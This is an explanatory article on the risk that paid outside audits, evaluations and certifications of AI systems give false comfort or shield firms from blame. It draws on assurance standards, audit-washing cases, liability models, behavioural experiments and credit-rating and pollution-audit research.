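# Rubber-stamp risk in third-party AI assurance

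## What outside approval of an AI system is, and how it can mislead

In third-party assurance, an outsider examines a claim about a product or an organisation and writes a report that other people can rely on. Accountants have examined company finances this way since the nineteenth century. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) now commission similar examinations of their systems and cite the results when they release a model or answer a critic. The outsider, here called an "assessor", may be an auditor, an evaluator or a certifier. An "approval" is any favourable statement that the company can cite, from a formal certificate to one quoted sentence. Rubber-stamp risk is the risk that an approval adds little evidence of safety, yet people use it to justify or defend a decision.

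In a hypothetical case, a company sells an AI assistant that answers nurses' questions about drug doses. In March it pays an outside laboratory to test version 4. The laboratory asks the model 600 questions, finds three dangerous answers, and reports that version 4 met the threshold it had agreed with the company. In June the company releases version 5, which its engineers have trained on new data and connected to patient records. The announcement describes the product as "independently tested for safety", although nobody at the laboratory has seen version 5. When a patient receives a wrong dose in September, the company's lawyers present the March report as proof that the company took care.

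The laboratory did honest work, but the hospitals that bought version 5 still had false comfort, meaning more confidence in the system than the examination supported. The company also had a document it could use to deflect criticism.

### Kinds of examination and kinds of assessor

People use "audit" for almost any outside look at an AI system. In a stricter sense, an auditor checks a system or an organisation against set criteria and reports findings. In an evaluation, the evaluator measures a model with tests, such as the 600 dosing questions, and reports the scores, sometimes without judging whether they are good enough. In certification, a body declares that a product or an organisation meets a published standard. An advisory review is expert advice that the firm need not follow.

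A certificate can cover something different from what a buyer cares about. For example, certification to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI, shows that a company has the required policies, risk processes and documents. Brown (2026) points out in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* that the same company can still deploy a hiring model with biased outputs, and that an audit of its management system will not catch this.

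Assessors also differ in their ties to the firm. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) divides audits into three categories: first-party audits by the firm's own staff, second-party audits by contractors, and third-party audits by researchers, journalists or other bodies that have no contract with the firm. By that definition, any assessor a firm hires is a second-party auditor, as the dosing laboratory was. In everyday usage, "third-party" often means any outsider, paid or not. This difference has caused at least one public dispute. Pymetrics, which sells software for screening job candidates, funded an audit by academic contractors, several of its employees co-wrote the resulting paper, and the company marketed it as a third-party audit. Many researchers in the community around the conference that had accepted the paper objected in an open letter.

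### The parts of an assurance engagement

Accountants have rules for what must be in place before anyone should rely on an outsider's conclusion. For subjects other than past financial accounts, these rules are in *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), a standard from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). It has five roles, and one organisation can fill several of them.

| Role | What it involves | In the dosing case |
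|---|---|---|
| Responsible party | Answers for the thing under examination | The company |
| Measurer or evaluator | Measures that thing against the criteria | The laboratory |
| Engaging party | Hires the practitioner | The company |
| Practitioner | Gathers evidence and issues the conclusion | The laboratory |
| Intended users | Rely on the report | Perhaps the hospitals; nobody wrote it down |

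Assurance requires at least three separate parties: one responsible for what is being examined, one that examines it, and one that will use the result. Because the laboratory ran the 600 questions itself, accountants would call this a direct engagement. If the company had run them and the laboratory had checked its figures, they would call it an attestation engagement.

The practitioner also needs criteria, which are the benchmarks for the measurement. Criteria must be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, and the intended users must be able to see them. "The assistant is safe" does not meet these requirements, but "Fewer than one dangerous answer in a hundred, on questions drawn from nurses' real queries" might, once someone has defined "dangerous".

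The assurance level is a stated grade of how much confidence the examination supports. In a reasonable assurance engagement, the practitioner reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and gives a positive opinion that the error rate is, in all material respects, what the company states. In a limited assurance engagement, the practitioner does less work, accepts more risk, and gives a negative conclusion that nothing came to the practitioner's attention to suggest that the stated rate is materially wrong. A hurried reader may confuse the two conclusions, so a practitioner who gives limited assurance must also write that its level is "substantially lower" than that of reasonable assurance.

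Several other rules are directly relevant to AI. A practitioner must refuse an assurance engagement if the client's limits on scope would make a conclusion impossible, unless the law requires the practitioner to accept. If the criteria serve a special purpose, the practitioner must warn readers in the report that the results may not suit another purpose. The practitioner has no duty to run further checks after the date of the report, so the laboratory would not have had to test version 5. However, the practitioner must respond to new facts that might have changed the report.

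The IAASB distinguishes assurance from two other services, consulting and agreed-upon procedures. Consulting is generally for the client's benefit alone, and the client and consultant agree on its scope. In an agreed-upon procedures engagement, the practitioner carries out steps agreed with the client and reports the factual findings without an overall conclusion. Much AI model testing seems closer to agreed-upon procedures than to assurance, because the developer and evaluator agree on a list of tests and the evaluator reports the scores. Such work can be excellent, but it includes no opinion from the evaluator on whether the system is safe. If a firm cites the scores as though the evaluator had judged the system safe, that judgment is the firm's own.

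### What AI assessments tend to lack

The largest gap is in criteria, a lesson Brown draws from the European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires very large online platforms to undergo independent audits. The European Commission modelled the audit rules on ISAE 3000 and asked for reasonable assurance. Auditors could handle procedural questions, such as whether a platform had a process for managing risk, but they found almost no established criteria for judging how the algorithms behaved, and each audit firm wrote its own. Brown works at BABL AI, which audits algorithms and lobbied for the Commission's approach, and so has an interest in arguing that the accountants' framework fits. Brown's admission that most of the framework's technical content is missing is more credible because it runs against that interest.

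Brown also lists a shortage of people who know both assurance and machine learning, and an unsettled question about how much evidence is enough. Unlike a balance sheet, a model's answers vary from run to run and from one setting to another, so an auditor has to decide how many to check. Three dangerous answers in 600 is a rate of 0.5%, but by ordinary statistics the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 1.5%. A hospital whose nurses ask 10,000 questions a month might therefore get anywhere from ten to 150 dangerous answers. That range assumes the nurses ask the sort of questions the laboratory asked.

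The broadest look at working practice is the field scan by Costanza-Chock and colleagues. They identified 438 people at 189 organisations involved in AI auditing, interviewed ten leading figures, and received 152 survey replies, 56 of them from people who had taken part in an audit. Only 7% of auditors used a standardised framework and set of tools. The researchers asked 43 people for a link to their audit process; seven supplied documentation and four supplied results, while several cited client confidentiality. No first-party auditor reported lacking necessary access to data or technical components, but 58% of second-party and 50% of third-party auditors did. Eighty per cent had recommended changes that nobody carried out.

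Only sixteen respondents had done second-party audits and only eleven had done third-party ones. Most replies came from the United States, and the auditors were describing their own work. The survey also predates the current generation of AI models, but its main finding has held up. In September 2026, Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* still found no standard for a rigorous AI audit. At the time, Anthropic's chief executive was proposing embedded evaluators, who would be outside assessors with continuing access inside an AI firm, much like an employee's.

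### Ethics-washing, audit-washing, safety-washing

"Greenwashing" is when a firm advertises small environmental gestures to look cleaner than it is. Critics have adapted the term to describe firms that take credit for an outside review even though the necessary parts of one are missing.

Ethics-washing means using ethics boards, principles or advisers to look responsible without changing conduct. An early printed use of the term is in *Ethics as an escape from regulation* (Wagner, 2018), which credits a talk by Chris Marsden in Cambridge on 29 May 2018. Wagner describes a conference panel where a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team stressed how ethically the company behaved, while blaming the British government for the sharing of 1.6 million people's health data without a legal basis.

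The term "ethics washing" spread in 2019. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger sat on the European Commission's expert group on AI, and when its ethics guidelines appeared that April, he attacked them in an op-ed. In the extract in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he calls the text "a compromise of which I am not proud", but also the best in the world on its subject. He used the term more narrowly than is usual, for companies that "organise and cultivate ethical debates" to delay regulation, as quoted in Times Higher Education. *Digital ethicswashing*, a systematic review by Schultz, Conti and Seele (2024), treats his criticism as the point from which the problem gained prominence.

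One of Wagner's remedies for empty ethics was independent outside oversight. Within a few years, the misuse of such oversight had its own name, audit-washing, which means using a weak or narrow audit to suggest that a system meets norms or laws. Goodman and Trehu (2022), a law professor and a researcher at a policy institute, give the fullest account of it in *AI Audit Washing and Accountability*. They called the expectation that AI audits would work like established financial audits "fanciful at this stage". In *AI System Evaluations* (2024), the US government's telecommunications agency, NTIA, credits them with coining the word. But they put it in quotation marks and cited a 2021 essay by Mona Sloane for it, so it may be slightly older.

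The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* claims that a bad audit can be worse than none. According to the paper, such an audit is meaningless at best, and at worst it distracts from harms or excuses them and creates a "permission structure" around a poorly designed system. The paper traces this danger to four questions that laws and contracts tend to leave open.

Audits of AI systems can differ in who conducts them, what they examine, and how and by whose standards they measure. HireVue, another seller of hiring software, advertised that its product had passed a civil rights audit. Critics questioned the auditor's independence and the scope of the work, and anyone who wanted to read the result had to sign a non-disclosure agreement. An auditor may examine code, training data, the people who override the system or the managers who set its goals, before or after release.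 Goodman and Trehu read the Digital Services Act as requiring auditors to check that a platform has assessed its own risks and acted consistently with its findings. Auditors need not assess the risks themselves, on this reading. If auditors use their own standards, nobody can compare their results.

The remaining question is *why* the audit is done, which covers its purpose and what happens if the firm falls short. Their main example is Facebook, which commissioned an audit in 2018 under pressure from Congress and civil rights groups. The auditors' scathing 89-page final report, published in July 2020, called the company's decision to leave up certain posts by President Trump a serious setback for civil rights. Facebook's chief operating officer answered that the company would adopt more of the proposals but not all of them, and no mechanism existed to make it adopt the rest. So a firm can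 engage in audit-washing even with a harsh auditor, because it can gain credit for having submitted to the audit.

Goodman and Trehu add that even a competent audit can have harmful effects. Firms may do only what the standard requires, since they have little reason to do more. Staff may avoid looking for problems that an auditor could later find. And an audit of a product that should not exist, such as a tool that claims to read character from faces, may make it seem respectable. Their cases and legal texts are enough to prove that audit-washing happens, but not to estimate how often. They welcome the growth of auditing and want the four answers written down.

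Safety-washing means presenting work or test results as evidence of safety when they show little about it. Scholl (2022), in *Safetywashing*, gave an early written account. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in a paper also titled *Safetywashing*, applied the idea to research and reported that many benchmarks labelled "safety" largely track a model's general capability. A developer can therefore present an ordinary capability gain as a safety gain. An assessor who uses such a benchmark in good faith will unintentionally produce the same kind of misleading evidence.

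### Three failures

The washing words run together problems that need different cures.

An approval is evidence of safety only to the extent that an unsafe system would have failed to get it. Suppose that four in five systems are safe, and that an assessor approves 95% of the safe ones and 90% of the unsafe ones. An approval then raises the chance that a system is safe from 80% to about 81%. If the assessor approves only 10% of the unsafe ones, an approval raises that chance to 97%, but the certificate looks the same. The German Marshall Fund paper gives an example from the privacy assessments that the US Federal Trade Commission requires after many settlements. Google submitted one that suggested perfect compliance for a period in which several courts had ruled against the company, in some cases on facts suggesting violations of federal wiretapping law.

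Sometimes the approval is sound but people read it too broadly. The March test was good evidence about version 4 on 600 questions. The company also used it as evidence about version 5 and about a new power over patient records, and cited it to claim "safety". A better test would not have prevented this, because the mistake was in how the company used the result.

People sometimes also use the approval to deflect blame, and they can do this even when it is rigorous and accurately described. The lawyers in September only needed the report to exist, not to be informative. A manager who expects to point to the assessor later may also look less carefully now, well before any harm occurs. Economists call this moral hazard, which means taking less care because someone else will bear part of the loss or blame.

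### Why have outsiders at all?

Without outside audits, the public has only the firm's word. Costanza-Chock and colleagues note that firms seldom publish first-party audits, and that outsiders can rarely tell whether anyone acted on them. Some of the best-known findings about harmful algorithms came from people with no contract to audit them. Reporters at ProPublica showed that a score for predicting reoffending wrongly flagged Black defendants as likely to reoffend more often than it did white defendants. The Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine government algorithms in 2022 and failed six, which suggests its review was not a rubber stamp. But there the state was auditing itself and had access that a private assessor might not get.

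On one view, weak AI audits are an early stage that the field can outgrow, as financial auditing did. When English law first required company audits in the mid-nineteenth century, auditors had no organised profession, training requirements or common rules. Independent audits became standard in American markets only after the crash of 1929, and legislators tightened the rules again after Enron. NTIA officials heard the warnings about audit-washing and still recommended mandatory audits for high-risk AI systems. In the field scan, 95% of respondents wanted audits to be mandatory for at least some systems, though many of them work in the field that would benefit.

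The argument is a good one for having assessors, but a weaker one for trusting any particular approval. People who know they have only a company's word can discount it. If they believe an independent laboratory has checked, they may stop discounting, and a weak audit can then leave them worse informed than no audit would. This depends on how much they can find out about the examination behind the approval.

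### The chain an approval passes through

An approval goes through five steps between the first contact with an assessor and the end of any court case. The first is the choice of assessor. The dosing company chose and paid its laboratory, and might have gone elsewhere if the terms had been stricter. A government can take over part of that choice by designating private assessors, known as independent verification organizations, to check AI systems against a standard. Brown reports that Virginia's legislature ordered a study of the idea in April 2026. The second step is agreeing on the scope, which here was version 4 and 600 questions, with no patient records. The third is the report, whose finding of "met the agreed threshold" had become "independently tested for safety" by the time it reached the hospitals.

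Someone then approved the June release. It matters whether that person had read the March report, and whether a bad result could have stopped the release or only embarrassed the company.

The last step is the lawsuit, where some legal rules would give the report weight. A safe harbour reduces or removes liability for firms that meet a stated condition, such as certification. A rebuttable presumption is milder. The court assumes that a certified firm took due care unless the injured person proves otherwise. Under either rule, the patient's case could depend on whether a judge accepts a test of version 4 as evidence that the firm took due care with version 5.

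## Why an approval can make a firm less careful

A pass lowers the chance that a system is dangerous, but perhaps by less than people expect. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that one system in five has a dangerous flaw and that the assessor wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones. If the assessor catches 60% of the flawed systems, 80 flawed and 760 sound systems in every 1,000 pass, so a system that passes still has a 9.5% chance of being flawed. If the assessor catches only 30%, the chance is 15.6%, not far below the 20% before the assessment. The assessor would have to catch about 96% of the flawed systems to bring the chance down to 1%.

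This calculation keeps the share of flawed systems fixed at 20%. In practice, the share depends on how carefully firms build and test their systems, and a firm that expects a pass to protect it may take less care. If that raised the share to 37%, a system that passed the better assessor would be as likely to have a flaw as an unexamined system was before. With the weaker assessor, this would happen at just over 25%.

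### Liability and care

People who may have to pay for an injury have a reason to prevent it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) applies this argument to AI. It is a staff analysis of a bill whose original version would have protected developers of certified systems from most injury claims. The analysis argues that developers with such protection would have little economic reason to look for new risks or do more than the certificate required, which it calls a "check-the-box" approach to safety. It gives hypothetical cases to support this argument but no measurements.

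A small model shows what the argument depends on. Its figures are illustrative and are not estimates for any real firm. A firm is about to release a system that could cause one serious accident, with harm worth $100 million. The firm can spend x million dollars on care, such as testing, monitoring and safety staff. If it spends nothing, the chance of the accident is 10%, and each further million cuts the remaining chance by about 63%:

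chance of harm = 0.1 × e^(−x)

A firm that must pay for all the harm expects total costs of x + 10e^(−x) million dollars. It spends on care until the last dollar saves one dollar of expected damages, which happens when 10e^(−x) = 1, or x = 2.30. The firm therefore spends $2.30 million, and the chance of harm is 1%.

Now suppose that an approval removes 80% of the firm's liability. The firm expects to pay only $20 million for an accident, so its expected costs are x + 2e^(−x), which are lowest at x = 0.69. The chance of harm is then 5%. An assessor who prevents 60% of these harms by catching faults before release lowers the chance to 2%, which is still twice the risk from a firm with full liability and no assessor.

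If the approval removes a share s of liability and the assessor catches a share c of the harms, the remaining chance of harm is 1% × (1 − c)/(1 − s). So in this model, the approval reduces harm only if the share caught exceeds the share of liability removed. The table shows the results for an assessor who catches 60% of the harms.

| Share of liability removed | Spending on care | Chance of harm before the assessor's check | Chance after it |
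|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2.30 million | 1% | 0.4% |
| 50% | $1.61 million | 2% | 0.8% |
| 60% | $1.39 million | 2.5% | 1% |
| 80% | $0.69 million | 5% | 2% |

The share of liability that an approval removes depends on the legal rule. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes protection only against claims over users' misuse of an AI model, and describes weaker versions that stop applying above a certain size of harm or give the firm only a rebuttable presumption. The safe harbour in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) covers firms that find violations through auditing, disclose them promptly and correct them, but excludes some serious or bad-faith cases. Firms with partial protection still expect to pay for some of the harm, and in the model they spend more on care than fully protected firms.

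### What the result depends on

The break-even rule depends on the assumed shape of the curve. If later millions reduced the risk less effectively, so that the chance of harm were 10% divided by (1 + x), the same firm would accept a 3.2% risk under full liability and a 7.1% risk with the approval. The assessor who catches 60% would reduce the 7.1% to 2.8%, which is below 3.2%, so the approval would do slightly more good than harm.

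The model also assumes that expecting the assessor to catch mistakes does not lead the firm to cut its care further. This assumption is reasonable if a failed assessment costs the firm about as much, in rework and delay, as the $20 million it would pay after an accident. If failing costs nothing and the firm counts on the assessor, it spends nothing on care, and the risk is 10% before the check and 4% after it. If failing costs $100 million, perhaps because the firm loses the whole launch, it spends $1.92 million on care, and the risk is about 1.5% before the check and 0.6% after it. The cost of a failed assessment can therefore matter more than the assessor's skill.

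Supporters of certification can use the same model to defend a liability shield. So far the firm has received approval however little it spends on care. Suppose instead that the assessor can observe the firm's care and approves only firms that reach a minimum. A fully liable firm expects total costs of $3.30 million. With the shield, it could spend about $3.2 million on care and be no worse off. The assessor could therefore require enough care to reduce the risk to 0.4%, even before catching any faults. The *Framework* relies on a similar bargain when it calls a full shield ideal for persuading firms to take part.

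That defence works only if the assessor can measure care and insists on a high minimum. The California Senate Judiciary Committee doubted that certifiers would insist on one, because those that compete for business have a reason to lower their standards. It is also doubtful that assessors can measure care, because there are few agreed criteria for AI assessments.

There is also an economic objection to judging the approval by harm alone, because an approval can increase harm and still lower total costs. Under full liability, care and expected harm together cost $3.30 million. With the 80% shield and the 60% assessor, they cost $2.69 million, even though the risk is twice as high. The model leaves out the assessor's fee and the cost of repairs, so the approval would lower total costs only if these came to less than $0.61 million. But the firm would keep the saving, and injured people would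 bear $1.6 million of expected harm without compensation.

The firm in the model cares only about what it will have to pay. This assumption is too cynical for many firms, though it fits some risks better than others. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), which discusses insurance for AI developers, moral hazard is typically greater when the harm falls on other people. People who could be hurt in an accident have a reason to be careful whatever the insurer pays. The staff of the dosing company in the earlier example lack that reason because they do not take the drugs themselves.

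A shield does the most harm where the courts would have worked well, so the argument against it is weaker when firms already expect to pay little. Patients may never learn that a wrong answer injured them, or may be unable to prove it, and a small firm may go bankrupt before it pays. In the model, a firm that expects to pay only $10 million of the $100 million spends nothing on care, with or without an approval. The shield therefore cannot reduce its care, and the 60% assessor cuts the risk from 10% to 4%. With these figures, the approval reduces harm whenever the firm would otherwise have expected to pay less than a quarter of the damage.

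### Passing on the blame

An approval may also make a firm less careful where no law protects it, because managers worry about blame as well as damages. Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, measured how much blame people can pass to someone else. They put students in Zurich into groups of four and gave each group 20 points to divide, each worth about $2.40. The first player could choose a fair split of five points each, or an unfair one that gave the first two players nine points each and the other two one each. In some groups, the first player could also hand the choice to the second player, who gained just as much from the unfair split. One of the two remaining players could then spend a point to take up to seven points from the others.

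These players assigned an average of 4.27 penalty points to a first player who chose the unfair split directly. When the first player handed the choice to a second player who chose the unfair split, they assigned an average of only 1.31 points to the first player and 3.96 to the second. First players seem to have expected this, since 56% handed over the choice when they could be punished, compared with 17% when they could not. In a version with ten rounds, they handed it over more often as they gained experience.

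The comparison is loose because an assessor seldom makes the release decision. Oexl and Grossman (2013), in *Shifting the blame to a powerless intermediary*, tested something closer to a rubber stamp: an intermediary who could choose only between two unfair outcomes. Players who delegated the choice to this intermediary were still punished less, and earned more, than those who made the selfish choice themselves.

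Bartling and Fischbacher suggest that shifting blame can be one reason for hiring outside advisers. They quote a consultancy that advertised interim executives as a way to get through unpopular decisions while leaving the permanent leaders "untainted". Neither experiment measured care, but in the Zurich experiment the first player's penalty fell by more than two-thirds even though that player had no legal protection, and in the model a firm that expects to lose less spends less on care.

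### Relying on someone else's check

Diffusion of responsibility occurs when people feel less responsible for a task because others share it. Psychologists call the drop in effort that can follow "social loafing". In an AI firm, engineers usually do their work before the assessor arrives, while managers read the assessor's report before approving the release. The experiments give more reason to worry about the managers than about the engineers.

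*Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) reports two experiments in which people searched 320 images for a rare target letter, a task modelled on breast cancer screening. In each experiment, about 20 people worked alone and 40 worked in pairs, with one partner searching after the other. In the first experiment, neither partner saw the other's marks, and neither made less effort than people working alone.

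In the second experiment, the first inspectors knew that a partner would see their marks. They spent 8.89 seconds on each image, compared with 7.62 seconds for people working alone. The difference just missed statistical significance. This is mild evidence against the moral hazard argument, since engineers who know that an outsider will examine their work may take more care.

The second inspectors saw marks that supposedly came from a very reliable partner. They spent 7.02 seconds on each image, significantly less than the first inspectors but not significantly less than people working alone. In the last quarter of the task, the marks stopped, leaving the second inspectors to look for nine targets without help. They found 3.05 on average, compared with 3.21 for people working alone. Cymek had predicted that the second inspectors would loaf but did not find this. In both experiments, two people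 together found far more targets than one.

Another experiment from the same university did find a loss. *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) describes a test in which 42 students looked for defects in pictures of circuit boards. Some worked alone, and others received boards that a robot had supposedly inspected and marked. The marks covered about 95% of the defects but missed five near the end. Students who worked after the robot found 3.3 of these five on average, compared with 4.2 for those who worked alone. Both groups had looked at almost the whole surface of every board and said they had tried hard. The researchers suspect that the students with the robot paid less attention to what they were looking at. If so, a firm's records may not reveal the problem, because a manager can read every page of an assessor's report and still think less about what is missing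 from it.

Cymek's review of earlier work includes a simulated chemical plant where two people together checked an automated system no more than one person did alone. It also cites interview studies in which people double-checking drug doses risked making less effort, neglecting the check under time pressure and deferring to authority. People seem most likely to reduce their effort when they can see a reliable partner's result and have other work to do. Both conditions often apply to an executive who already has an approval and has a release date to meet.

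### Moral licensing and unasked questions

Moral licensing is when people behave worse after doing something good, as though the good deed had earned them permission. A firm that has submitted to an outside audit might feel free to cut corners elsewhere. The evidence for moral licensing is mixed. *Licensing via Credentials* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) repeated a well-known 2001 experiment online with 932 people. Participants first picked one of five job applicants. For some, the outstanding applicant was a woman or a Black man, so picking that person gave them a credential, or evidence that they weren't prejudiced. Participants then said whether another job suited men or women better, or White or Black people. In the original study, people with a credential were more willing to state a preference for men or for White people. In the repeat, the effect was close to zero for ethnicity and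 reversed for gender.

*Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect* (Rotella, Jung and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial explanation, based on 115 experiments with 21,770 participants. After a correction for publication bias, the licensing effect was about half a standard deviation when other people observed the participants and about zero when nobody did. People may therefore license themselves because they have secured a good reputation, rather than because they feel virtuous. The result for observed participants is more relevant here because an approval is a public credential. But the observed and unobserved experiments also differed in other ways, and the comparison cannot explain why Xiao and colleagues found a reversed effect for gender.

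Two studies of employees also had conflicting results. *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires* reports an experiment that hired more than 1,500 workers and found that 24% more of them shirked their main duties when the employer introduced social responsibility into the job. Burbano and Chiles (2018) found in a survey of full-time American workers that such programmes reduced people's stated intention to lie to their employer. Actual conduct is better evidence than stated intentions, but neither study concerned product safety. Moral licensing is too uncertain to be a major part of the case against approvals.

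Managers can also stop asking questions without feeling virtuous. *Ignorance by choice*, by Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, analysed 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people in experiments on wilful ignorance, where participants could avoid learning how their choice would affect someone else. Neuroscience News reported that 40% chose not to learn. People were 15.6 percentage points more likely to be generous when the experimenters told them the consequences than when they could remain ignorant.

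An approval gives a manager a respectable reason not to ask further questions, because experts have already looked. In the dosing case, a manager who asked whether the March test covered patient records might have had to delay the June release. Legal protection can strengthen this motive. The Californian staff argued that the original bill would give companies using a certified system a reason not to examine its dangers. The companies would be liable only for intentional misconduct, which they could deny more easily if they didn't know about the dangers.

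None of these experiments took place inside an AI developer, so the behavioural case rests on analogy. No published study appears to cover whether such firms cut their own testing after an outside approval, whether their managers ask fewer questions, or how much liability they expected to face before the approval. Researchers could compare hours of internal testing, delayed releases and later incidents between firms assessed earlier and firms assessed later, where the timing was unrelated to safety.

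### What random inspections did for workplace safety

Outside scrutiny can also make firms more careful. Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety regulator randomly selected some sites in dangerous industries for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of the inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones. Relative to the comparison group, injury rates fell by 9.4% (95% confidence interval about 2% to 18%) and injury costs fell by 26% (about 8% to 51%). The researchers found no evidence that the inspections led to job losses, lower sales or a greater risk of closing.

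Levine (2012) told Congress that the decline lasted at least five years. The researchers counted injuries from workers' compensation claims rather than employers' own logs, because inspectors often tell firms to keep better logs. An inspected firm may then record more injuries even though it has fewer. AI incident reports could mislead in the same way, since a developer that starts logging failures properly after an audit will look less safe than before.

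The US Department of Labor rated the study's causal evidence only as moderate, though Levine compared the study to a clinical trial. The regulator had picked the inspected firms at random, but the researchers did not know which firms had been in the draw but not picked, so they built a comparison group by matching firms on industry, region and size. The two groups had similar injury trends before the inspections, which makes the result credible, though other differences between them could have contributed to it.

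Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a later study by the same three researchers, used a true lottery. It followed 13,251 workplaces in a federal programme, and those the lottery selected for inspection had 3% fewer serious injuries over about four years. Only about 80% of the selected workplaces were inspected, which implies a 4% reduction for those that were. The result just missed statistical significance (p = 0.07).

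*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) reported a larger effect for the federal programme, with 9% fewer serious injuries over five years, or 2.4 fewer for each inspection. Part of the gap may arise because 24% of the workplaces that lost the lottery were inspected within the next three years anyway, and the 4% figure is not adjusted for this. Together, the studies suggest that inspections prevent injuries, though perhaps by only a few per cent.

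These inspections differed from a purchased approval in ways that matter in the model. The employer did not choose the inspector or decide whether to be inspected. Inspectors enforced existing rules, so failing an inspection had consequences. The share of liability removed was zero, and workers could still claim compensation for injuries. Under those conditions, even an inspector who misses most hazards can reduce harm.

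A purchased approval has more in common with the voluntary safety programmes that Levine discussed in the same testimony. Members of the federal scheme have injury rates far below their industry's average, but firms must have a below-average rate to join and stay. Levine imagined 100 firms with average injury rates that adopt the scheme's methods, and assumed the methods have no effect. Two years later, some firms have fewer injuries by luck, and only those may join. The scheme then appears to have reduced its members' injuries.

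AI developers that seek an approval may likewise already be the careful ones, or may publicise only good results. Simply comparing approved and unapproved firms would therefore reveal little about the effect of approval. The Californian study did not cover consultations or voluntary programmes, so evidence about assessors hired by firms must come from other research, such as an experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India.

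## Who chooses, pays and lets in the assessor

A client can influence an assessor's findings without asking anyone to lie. In the dosing case, the company could have asked four laboratories how they would test version 4 and hired the one with the easiest questions. The laboratory's staff then had to decide which answers counted as dangerous. If three answers were clearly dangerous and five were doubtful, counting all eight would have raised the error rate from 0.5% to 1.3%, above a 1% limit. The staff also knew that the company would soon need someone to test version 5 and could hire another laboratory.

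Findings can become more lenient overall even if no assessor gives way to pressure or changes how it judges. If some laboratories honestly use stricter methods than others, companies that want a pass will send their work to the lenient ones, which will grow while the strict ones shrink.

AI developers also control access. A consumer magazine can buy a toaster and test it, but only the developer can let an outsider examine an unreleased model or internal records, or interview the staff who built the model. An assessor who charges nothing can therefore still lose access by publishing a harsh report.

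### Three models of a paid opinion

Alessandro Lizzeri's *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (1999) describes a certifier that never lies but tells buyers very little. In the model, sellers know how good their products are but buyers don't. The only certifier announces its fee and what it will reveal, and each seller then decides whether to pay.

Suppose 200 sellers have products whose values to a buyer are spread evenly from −$100,000 (harmful) to $100,000. Buyers pay nothing for an uncertified product. If the certifier publishes each product's exact value, a seller will pay only if the product is worth more than the fee. The certifier then earns the most by charging $50,000, which 50 sellers pay, for a total of $2.5 million. If the certifier reveals only whether a product is worth more than zero, buyers will pay $50,000 for any product that passes, because that is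 the average value of passing products. The certifier can charge all 100 passing sellers almost that much and earn nearly $5 million. It earns more by revealing less because sellers of below-average passing products will also pay for certification when buyers can't distinguish their products from better ones.

The certificate in this example has some value because it keeps harmful products off the market, but buyers cannot tell a product that barely passed from the best one. The certifier also bases the minimum standard on what the product is worth to buyers, so it ignores harm to anyone else. Lizzeri found that competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal everything they learn about a product.

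Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp reached a less hopeful result in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (2009). In their model, honest credit-rating agencies make random errors. The company that issues a security can see several ratings and publish the best, and investors take the published rating at face value. Published ratings are therefore too high on average, even though no agency inflates them.

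A similar calculation works for an AI firm that commissions opinions from three laboratories. Suppose, as before, that one system in five has a dangerous flaw. Each laboratory passes 90% of sound systems and 20% of flawed ones, and their errors are independent.

| What the firm does | Chance that a flawed system gets a pass to publish | Chance that a system with a published pass is flawed |
|---|---|---|
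| Commissions one opinion and publishes any pass | 20% | 5.3% |
| Commissions three and publishes the best | 48.8% | 10.9% |
| Commissions three, publishes all, and all are passes | 0.8% | 0.3% |

A firm that gets three opinions and shows readers only the best gives them worse evidence than a single opinion would, even though all three together would be much better evidence than one. Shopping for an assessor helps the firm less if the assessors all use the same test, because they will then tend to make the same mistakes. It helps more when assessors disagree, which Skreta and Veldkamp expected for complex assets. Assessors seem likely to disagree about AI systems because there are no agreed criteria.

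*The Credit Ratings Game* (2012), by Patrick Bolton, Xavier Freixas and Joel Shapiro, models a rating agency that knows whether an investment is good and can lie about it. The issuer sees the proposed rating, then pays only if it wants to use it. The agency inflates the rating when the fee exceeds the expected damage to its reputation. For example, an assessor might earn $300,000 from a pass and stand to lose $6 million of future business if caught passing a bad system. It would then gain from a false pass whenever the chance of getting caught was below 5%.

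In their model, agencies inflate ratings more when many investors are trusting, and during booms, when a failure is less likely to damage an agency's reputation. Competition makes this worse, because an issuer that dislikes one rating can try another agency. The model conflicts with Lizzeri's because the order of events differs. Lizzeri's certifier collects its fee whatever it finds and commits to a disclosure rule, so the client cannot reject a bad result. Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro recommended payment in advance and compulsory publication of every rating. Payment in advance would not be enough alone, since a firm could pay for three opinions and withhold two.

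### The Gujarat experiment

Evidence from credit ratings gives the models some support. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, where issuers paid one agency and investors paid the other. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. The paper's own study is a stronger test because it changed how auditors got their work and pay, then measured what happened.

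In 1996, the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat ordered highly polluting plants to submit yearly audits. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited in three seasons, measured pollutants, and reported to the plant and the state regulator. The court added safeguards similar to those now proposed for AI. Auditors needed technical degrees and had to renew their certification every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and an audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row. The regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports.

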